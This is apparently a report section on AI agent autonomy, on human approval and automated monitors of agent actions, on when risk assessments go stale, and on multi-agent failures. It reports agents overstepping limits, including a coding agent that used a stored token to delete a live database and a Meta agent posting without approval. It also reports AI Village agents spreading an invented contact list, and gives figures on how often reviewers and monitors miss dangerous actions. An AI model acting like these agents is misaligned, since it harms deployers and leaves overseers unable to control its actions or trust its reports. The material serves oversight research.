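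In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried a measure closer to what autonomy usually means. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and recorded who made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, with about 5 for novices and 12 for experts in the subject, so how much the agent did alone depended partly on the user, even when the product was the same.

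*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, who rated how much autonomy they gave agents on a five-point scale. About 53% gave high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning, but ratings differed much more between developers than between activities. A deployer that assesses an agent once, for one typical user, could therefore misjudge how that user's colleagues will use it.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI data to measure the total time each user's Codex agents ran in a day. In June, the median was 2.5 hours among OpenAI's active employees, and the heaviest 1% of users reached about 71 hours, which is possible only because several agents ran at once. If five agents each work for ten minutes, this method counts 50 minutes, while Anthropic's would record five ten-minute turns. The total also includes pauses of up to 30 minutes,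 and an agent may spend some of them waiting for a person. Most users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, citing the same study, reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Agents can therefore work long hours with frequent human involvement.

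The company has also begun to grade its AI research work by level, and of the measurements described here, this is the most similar to the published scales. On a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4, the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, put the March figure at 1%. None of the work had reached AL5.

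### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that people gave agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It offered three pieces of evidence. The longest turns had grown smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the agent already had. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

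The comparison with METR's figure is the weakest of the three. The five hours measure how long a human would take, so an agent working at seven times human speed would finish in about 43 minutes, leaving no gap. Anthropic warns in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across the two measures, but still says in the main text that together they suggest an overhang. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for "can handle", and METR's tests have no real-world consequences.

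The smooth growth has other explanations, some of which Anthropic itself gives. The product was improving daily, and users were attempting larger projects. Short turns also don't show that users are holding an agent back, because a task such as a one-line change may need only a 45-second turn.

The results from Anthropic's staff are better evidence, because sessions succeeded more often as people intervened less. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic released new models during the period. If the agent was improving, staff may have given it more freedom only as fast as it improved. Staff also know the product unusually well.

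Evidence from outside the company is less encouraging. In Baumann and colleagues' data, sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the final code introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. This suggests that completing a task is too narrow a test of whether an agent can handle more autonomy. It doesn't show that autonomy caused the difference, because an agent that writes most of the code may still be supervised, and the projects may have differed.

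Some overhang probably exists, since many users keep default settings they could safely relax for simple tasks, but its size is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing similar tasks done with more and less supervision, and counting the harm as well as the successes. Outside researchers can't easily do this with Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data for them.

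Such comparisons are most needed outside software. An engineer can run a program to see whether it works, but the retailer may not learn that a refund was wrong until it checks the accounts. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* found that business processes and operations were the largest use of its office agent in a sample of 1.2 million sessions from May.

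## Whether human approval reduces risk

Many Claude Code users let the agent act without asking, and experienced users do so more often. The effect on risk depends on how many harmful actions people would have stopped if the agent had asked.

The answer also affects how assessors should grade agents. Most scales treat an agent as less autonomous if a person must approve its actions, and tier schemes then require less of it. Suppose the retailer has an employee approve every refund before the agent pays it. On Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, the agent's autonomy falls from 4 to 1, and its risk score falls from 13.8 to 6.6:

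R = 0.6 × (4 × 1) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 6.6

The score falls by half whether the employee reads the requests or clicks through them. If the employee approves by habit, the new score understates the risk.

### Approval rates and a controlled test

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

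Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The refund agent wrongly grants 1% of requests, so an employee who caught every mistake would still approve about 99% of its decisions. The figure for plans suggests that users object more often when they have something substantial to read. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

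A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who rejects it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

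They stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic's counts also make it possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
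| **Tester stopped the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a person will catch what an automated check lets through.

The study is strong evidence that people can easily overlook a dangerous request among many harmless ones, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work. A bad command in the test environment threatened nothing of the testers' own, and an engineer protecting a company's live database might check more carefully. Fatigue also may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing the position of the dangerous request, so the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

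Anthropic was also defending its decision to make auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the version then in use wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what its user had authorised. Some of those 52 were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch some overreach. In the same post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

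Some evidence also comes from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

If the retailer's employee did no better than the testers, approval would reduce the refund agent's expected loss from $40 a day to about $34.56, or by 14%, while its risk score would fall by 52%. An employee who knows the refund policy might do much better, but the retailer would need evidence of that before relying on the lower score.

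### How well other reviewers do

Automation bias could explain the missed commands. So could approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so one study's catch rate may not apply in other settings.

Independent research has found much higher catch rates in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required.

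They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because there were only 18 requests, written in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which also gave people a reason to stay alert. But overreach isn't always harmful. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because it seemed useful, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

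Yan also tested whether people would be more careful if they received fewer requests. In a second group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so reducing the number of requests didn't make people noticeably more careful, at least in a session this short.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a deployer can't use that feeling to judge whether approvals work.

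Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks for which they gave a rating. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

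Participants readily noticed defects when a check failed visibly, but the extra alertness may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Many developers say they don't read every permission request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to describe their own habits generously.

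Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

These studies were short, so they can't show what happens after years of supervising agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to check it. If so, a reviewer who performs well at launch may need retesting later.

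### What the Singapore framework recommends

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. An unusual action might be choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. It also explains complex commands in plain language.

IMDA also wants organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, make the risk obvious, and avoid giving reviewers long logs. For complicated work, it may be better for a person to edit the agent's plan than to accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for each decision. Organisations should track how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving by habit.

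The studies support some of this advice better than the rest:

| IMDA's advice | Evidence for it | Weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | 77% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | Anthropic's testers usually missed a clearly dangerous command, even early in a session |
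| Keep requests short and clear, and show the risk | Yan's participants did fairly well with plain descriptions, and a visible failure helped those in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | Neither study compared short requests with long ones |
| Let people edit plans | Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans | Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily prevent harm |
| Track override rates | A reviewer who never overrides anything may not be reading | A low rate is also normal if the agent makes few mistakes |
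| Track response times | Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't | The longer time includes repairing the code |

The retailer would learn little about its employee from the override rate. If the agent wrongly grants one refund a day, a perfect reviewer overrides it about once a day, and one who misses half the mistakes overrides it about once every two days. The retailer would need some time to tell the two reviewers apart, and it wouldn't know how many mistakes each had missed.

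*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems and intervene well, instead of checking only that an approval step exists. The retailer could do this by adding invalid refunds to the employee's queue, with payment disabled. If the employee stopped 12 out of 40, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, and the agent's expected loss would be about $28 a day instead of $40. With only 40 tests, the true rate could be from just under 20% to about 45%, but that range is still more useful than assuming the employee catches everything.

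### Every action, a few checkpoints or monitoring

The main argument for requiring approval of every action is that a person can stop harm before it happens, including harm that nobody predicted when choosing the checkpoints. This design also blocked the most overreach of the three Yan tested. But reviewing every action takes time, and the work grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests make review reflexive long before anyone notices a failure.

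Using a few checkpoints saves people's attention for the decisions that matter most. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects other people. In an experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with the checkpoints. The experiment didn't measure how much harm the checkpoints prevented.

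The difficulty is choosing which actions need human approval. Some companies now let a model make part of that choice. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe an automated reviewer in the coding tool Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent can often find a safer alternative, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted. These are the company's own figures and don't include how many harmful actions the reviewer allowed.

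Anthropic favours monitoring over mandatory approval of every action. It argued in a February study that rules requiring such approval "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. On this view, regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less, but its argument is reasonable when harm builds up over many actions.

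Even a fairly inattentive employee can prevent most of the loss from a run of invalid refunds by switching the agent off after noticing one. Suppose fraudsters send the refund agent 100 invalid requests in a day, and an employee watching the payments has only a 5% chance of noticing each one. On average, the agent will pay about 19 invalid refunds before the one the employee notices, at a cost of about $760 instead of $4,000. This assumes that each chance is independent and that the employee notices a bad refund just after it goes out.

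The same person would be little use against a single irreversible action, because a 5% chance of noticing that an agent is about to delete a database leaves a 95% chance of losing it. Noticing afterwards doesn't help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". The retailer could reasonably monitor small refunds and require approval only for those above $100, but an agent that can delete a database also needs a limit outside the model or a reliable backup.

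### Approval for accountability

An organisation may want a person to make a decision even if that person catches few errors. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see the agent's scores and reasons, and can override its recommendations. A rejected applicant then has someone who can explain the decision, reconsider it and answer for it. A recruiter's real involvement can also affect whether the decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

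Accountability might also make reviewers check more carefully, since automation bias appears to vary with how accountable people are. An employee who must sign a written reason for a large refund may look more closely than one who only clicks a button, though none of the experiments above tested this.

The employee may take the blame without having any real control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that it currently falls almost entirely on users. If the retailer gives one employee a few seconds to judge each refund, it can hold that employee responsible for a mistake they had little chance of preventing. The employee needs enough time and evidence to judge the request, and the authority to refuse it or pause the agent.

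An assessor should therefore separately record who is accountable and how much risk the approval removes. The retailer could make a named employee responsible for every refund above $100 but still test the agent as if nobody were checking its work.

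## When an assessment stops being valid

The retailer's tests, caps and approval rules cover the refund agent as it was at launch. An assessment holds for one configuration in one setting, and either can change soon afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, that anyone who rewords an agent's prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent.

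### What can change

The retailer would make some changes itself and could keep a record of them. Others could happen without any decision by the retailer.

| What changes | Example | How the retailer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces it with a newer version | Rerun past requests and compare the decisions |
| Tools and permissions | An engineer connects another database | Compare the agent's actual permissions with the list in the assessment |
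| Memory | The agent starts keeping notes between conversations, including a customer's false claim | Run the same requests with and without the notes |
| People's habits | The employee who approves large refunds stops reading them | Add invalid refunds to the queue |
| Other agents | Customers send AI assistants to argue for refunds | Look for unusual speed, volume or repeated wording |

Memory is easy to overlook because it can change an agent's behaviour without anyone editing the agent. Reid and colleagues explain that an agent's decisions depend on its history, so it may act quite differently after several rounds of interaction. If the retailer ran each of its 300 past requests with an empty memory, it would learn little about how the agent behaves with six months of notes.

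A customer's AI assistant can also change the setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a later Gradient Institute report, warns that a company may think it controls every agent in its system even though a customer's agent or AI browser has already joined it. The retailer tested its agent on messages from people, but a customer's assistant could try hundreds of versions of a complaint overnight.

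### Giving the refund agent write access

Suppose many refund requests involve a wrong address, so an engineer gives the refund agent a tool for correcting customers' accounts. The agent could already read orders, and now it can also change a customer's name, email address and delivery address. Its model, instructions and amount of human involvement stay the same.

Several of IMDA's impact factors get worse, although the agent's autonomy doesn't change. The agent can now corrupt personal data as well as leak it, and it supports a second business process. The retailer can restore an old address from its logs, but it can't recover a parcel that has gone to a fraudster. The likelihood of harm also rises, because the agent has another task it could get wrong and a prompt injection can reach a tool that is more useful to an attacker.

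The new tool also weakens a limit that hasn't changed. The agent may email only the customer who placed the order, but it gets that customer's email address from the account. A fraudster who persuades the agent to change the address would receive the emails, and could then reset the password and take over the account. The $100 and $6,000 caps wouldn't help, because they apply to refunds and not to purchases made with a saved card. The retailer would need a new limit outside the model, such as a confirmation link that the account system sends to the old address before changing it.

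Whether the agent's risk tier changes depends on how carefully someone rescores it. On Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, the agent scored 13.8, and the middle tier starts at 15.2. If the assessor adds only the new tool and calls its changes reversible, the agent stays in the lightest tier:

0.6 × (4 × 4) + 0.4 × 13 = 14.8

If the assessor calls the changes irreversible and also raises impact from 4 to 6, the agent moves to the middle tier:

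0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 15.5 = 20.6

Under TrustX ARC, the agent was already in the top tier, so its tier can't rise. A company that reassessed agents only when they changed tier could miss the new tool under either scheme. Treating any new write permission as a reason for review would be safer.

The retailer should also repeat its old tests, because the new tool may affect how the agent handles refunds. For example, the agent might "correct" an account so that a doubtful request appears valid.

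### Autonomy certificates

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which cap an agent's level of autonomy, would also give an assessment a formal way to expire. Each certificate would hold only for a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives an independent certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent will behave at a particular level and no higher.
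2. The certifier, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the certifier issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read. If it fails, the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. When the agent's specifications or environment change, the developer must renew the certificate. Renewal can be quicker for minor updates.

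The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The autonomy case is narrower because it covers how independently the agent acts, not how much harm it could do.

Feng and colleagues say that a new tool that can alter a database is one change that could invalidate a certificate, so the retailer would have to go back to the certifier after giving the refund agent such a tool. But the agent would still settle most cases alone and pass a few to an employee, so it would probably get another level 4 certificate that looks the same as the first. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers prepare autonomy and safety cases together, and the retailer would need both.

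Frequent updates are a bigger problem. If a certifier takes two weeks and the developer releases a new version every week, the certified version will be two releases old when the certificate arrives. This pace is realistic, since Anthropic was improving Claude Code daily at the time of its February study. The quicker renewal would help only if someone could tell which updates were minor, and Feng and colleagues don't define "minor". They also report no trial of the procedure.

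*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests sorting changes by their effect on what an agent may do. Software first identifies which permissions might depend on what changed, and a closer check then determines whether the agent's authority is different. Changes that begin outside the agent count too. If the retailer's bank raised the spending limit on the agent's payment login, the agent could gain authority without anyone editing the agent itself.

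Certificates could probably remain valid through weekly updates if they covered a range of versions and relied on controls outside the model. If the refund tool sends every claim above $100 to an employee, it will do so whichever model the retailer installs. But a level 3 agent has to recognise when to ask for advice, and a new model may be worse at that. The certifier would need to test that ability again for each model, preferably automatically.

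### Tracking movement between tiers

A certificate expires when someone changes the product, but Engin and Hand are also concerned about systems whose role changes while their category stays the same. In their example, lenders classified credit-scoring software as "decision support", but staff increasingly deferred to its scores until the software was making the decisions in practice.

Engin and Hand propose tracking such systems along three dimensions:

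- **Decision authority:** whether a person or the system ultimately decides.
- **Process autonomy:** how far the system runs without human intervention.
- **Accountability:** how responsibility for the outcome is divided.

An organisation would set thresholds on each dimension and adjust its oversight as a system approached one. One threshold is when people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. Another is when a system moves from giving information to making decisions. A hospital could watch for this by recording how often clinicians override its diagnostic system.

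The retailer could likewise track how many large refunds its employee rejects. A sharp fall might mean that the agent now effectively decides large refunds too, which would be a reason to retest the employee.

An assessment based on the three dimensions could easily miss the new account tool. The agent's process autonomy and the person responsible for it would stay the same, and its decision authority would rise only if the retailer counted account changes as a new area of decision. Engin and Hand leave room for further dimensions, and action-space should be one of them for agents.

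The main argument for fixed tiers is that they are easier to enforce. A company can find out in advance which tests its tier requires, and a regulator can check whether it ran them. If the requirements depended on a score that kept changing, companies could dispute every measurement. Researchers already struggle to agree when they grade an agent's range of action from code that doesn't change.

Engin and Hand accept much of this. They warn that rules that change too quickly create uncertainty, and they acknowledge that a system's position is hard to measure. They would keep categories such as the EU's risk tiers as a baseline and use the dimensions to adjust oversight within each category. This division seems sensible, because a company can act on an early warning that would be too uncertain to justify a fine. However, they illustrate the approach with examples and don't test whether it detects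 problems sooner.

### Agents that are safe only separately

A company can also invalidate an agent's assessment by deploying another agent alongside it. Five agents form 10 possible pairs, and a sixth adds 5 more. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together. IMDA draws on their work in its list of multi-agent risks.

One agent's error can spread to others. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a sales chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. The last three agents do their jobs correctly with the wrong number, so a company that tested each of them alone might find no fault.

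**Conflicting goals.** IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Reid and colleagues show how such a conflict could escalate. In their example, one agent tries to keep products in stock and another delays orders to save cash. When the second starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

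**Converging behaviour.** Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that catches 90% of wrong refunds in tests, which should cut the expected loss from $40 a day to $4. If half of the wrong refunds in service come from tricks that fool both agents, the second agent will catch only 90% of the other half, and the loss will be $22 a day. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

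IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation creates agents faster than it can manage them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing the shutdown signal on to helpers and giving each one a time limit, so that they don't keep running after the agent that started them stops. It also notes that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work in progress, because an agent that checked its permissions only at the start could carry on with the old ones.

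According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies work together. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the shared error, and the agents' stored memories helped preserve it.

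Tests of single agents miss failures like this because they don't include the messages, shared files and repeated interactions that spread the error. Reid and colleagues recommend simulations in which the actual agents, with their planned tools and safeguards, work together in a virtual environment. Testers can break a tool or insert a faulty agent to see how the others respond. They need to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results.

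A simulation is still simpler than real use, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate it produces by a safety factor:

expected failure rate in use = p × n

Here p is the failure rate in the simulation, and n is larger when the assessor has less confidence in the simulation. If 0.2% of simulated refunds go wrong and the retailer chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for 1%. The choice of n is a judgement. The formula doesn't help if the simulation finds no failures, because the result is then zero whatever the value of n.

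### Gradual rollout, monitoring and change reviews

IMDA suggests starting a gradual rollout with experienced users, safer tools or less important systems. Singapore's GovTech did all three with its coding assistants. From October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech is now extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

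The retailer could do the same with its account tool by first allowing only corrections to names. But if the agent wrongly changes 1 account in 1,000, the retailer has about an 82% chance of seeing no error in the first 200 changes. Reid and colleagues add that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the full service, which can hide problems until the extra supervision ends. So the retailer should avoid adding customers and reducing supervision at the same time.

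Monitoring can catch some of what a pilot misses. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls, with the most serious alerts stopping the agent until a person has reviewed them. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes listing everything an agent depends on, setting minimum conditions for its use, and checking them on a schedule and after any relevant change. These checks are meant to detect operational failures, not to prove that the agent's decisions are right, so they would probably detect a broken connection to the order database but miss a fraudster's new excuse.

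IMDA lists four kinds of trigger for a change review: technical changes, changes in the agent's environment, worse or unusual performance, and new regulation. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, a full one for new models or greater autonomy, and an immediate risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, also recommends matching the review to the risk, because nobody can test every combination of inputs, tools and conditions.

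IMDA doesn't specify which review a new tool needs. Its treatment of prompt refinements as minor also fits awkwardly with the warning from Reid and colleagues that a reworded prompt makes a different agent. The retailer could resolve this by making the light review automatic, so that it can afford one after every edit:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Automatically rerun the 300 past requests and the attempts to break each limit |
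| New model | Do the same, then repeat the assisted evaluation |
| New write permission | Reassess the risks, set new limits and start with a small rollout |
| Another agent joins | Test the agents together |
| Refunds or account changes rise sharply | Pause the agent and investigate, even if nobody recorded a change |
| Six months without a review | Compare the agent's permissions and users with those in the assessment |

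### Incidents and evidence

GovTech's experience offers some evidence that a gradual rollout helps. The first phase exposed problems with network settings and the burden on human approvers, and GovTech changed the second phase in response. But its account in IMDA's framework gives no incident figures and no comparison with a faster rollout.

Incidents in 2025 and 2026 show that access and configuration matter, but these incidents don't closely match the situation that change reviews are designed for. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes car rental software. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that it ran into a login problem, found an access token stored elsewhere,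 and used it to delete the data. Nothing restricted what the token could do.

Neither report mentions a recent change to the agent's permissions, so a review triggered by changes might never have started. A check of every credential the agent could reach could have found the token. Monitoring would have been too slow, because the deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and began giving customers 48 hours to undo such deletions, according to ITPro.

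At Meta, a person made the change in access that caused the harm. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that in March 2026 an agent posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to view. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data and that the agent had made no technical changes. A rule requiring a second person to approve wider access might have prevented the exposure, but a review of the agent's permissions probably wouldn't have.

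Futurism also attributes at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025 to faulty changes by the company's AI coding tool, which in one case deleted a coding environment. The agent changed the systems around it, so the company needed to review the agent's work as well as changes to the agent.

Public incident records are a poor guide to how often reassessment succeeds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that incident databases mostly collect publicly known harms, while companies tend to keep smaller failures to themselves. If a review caught the flaw in the refund agent's email limit before launch, no database would record it. Researchers would need companies to share such near misses, the change that led to each one, and how long it took someone to notice.
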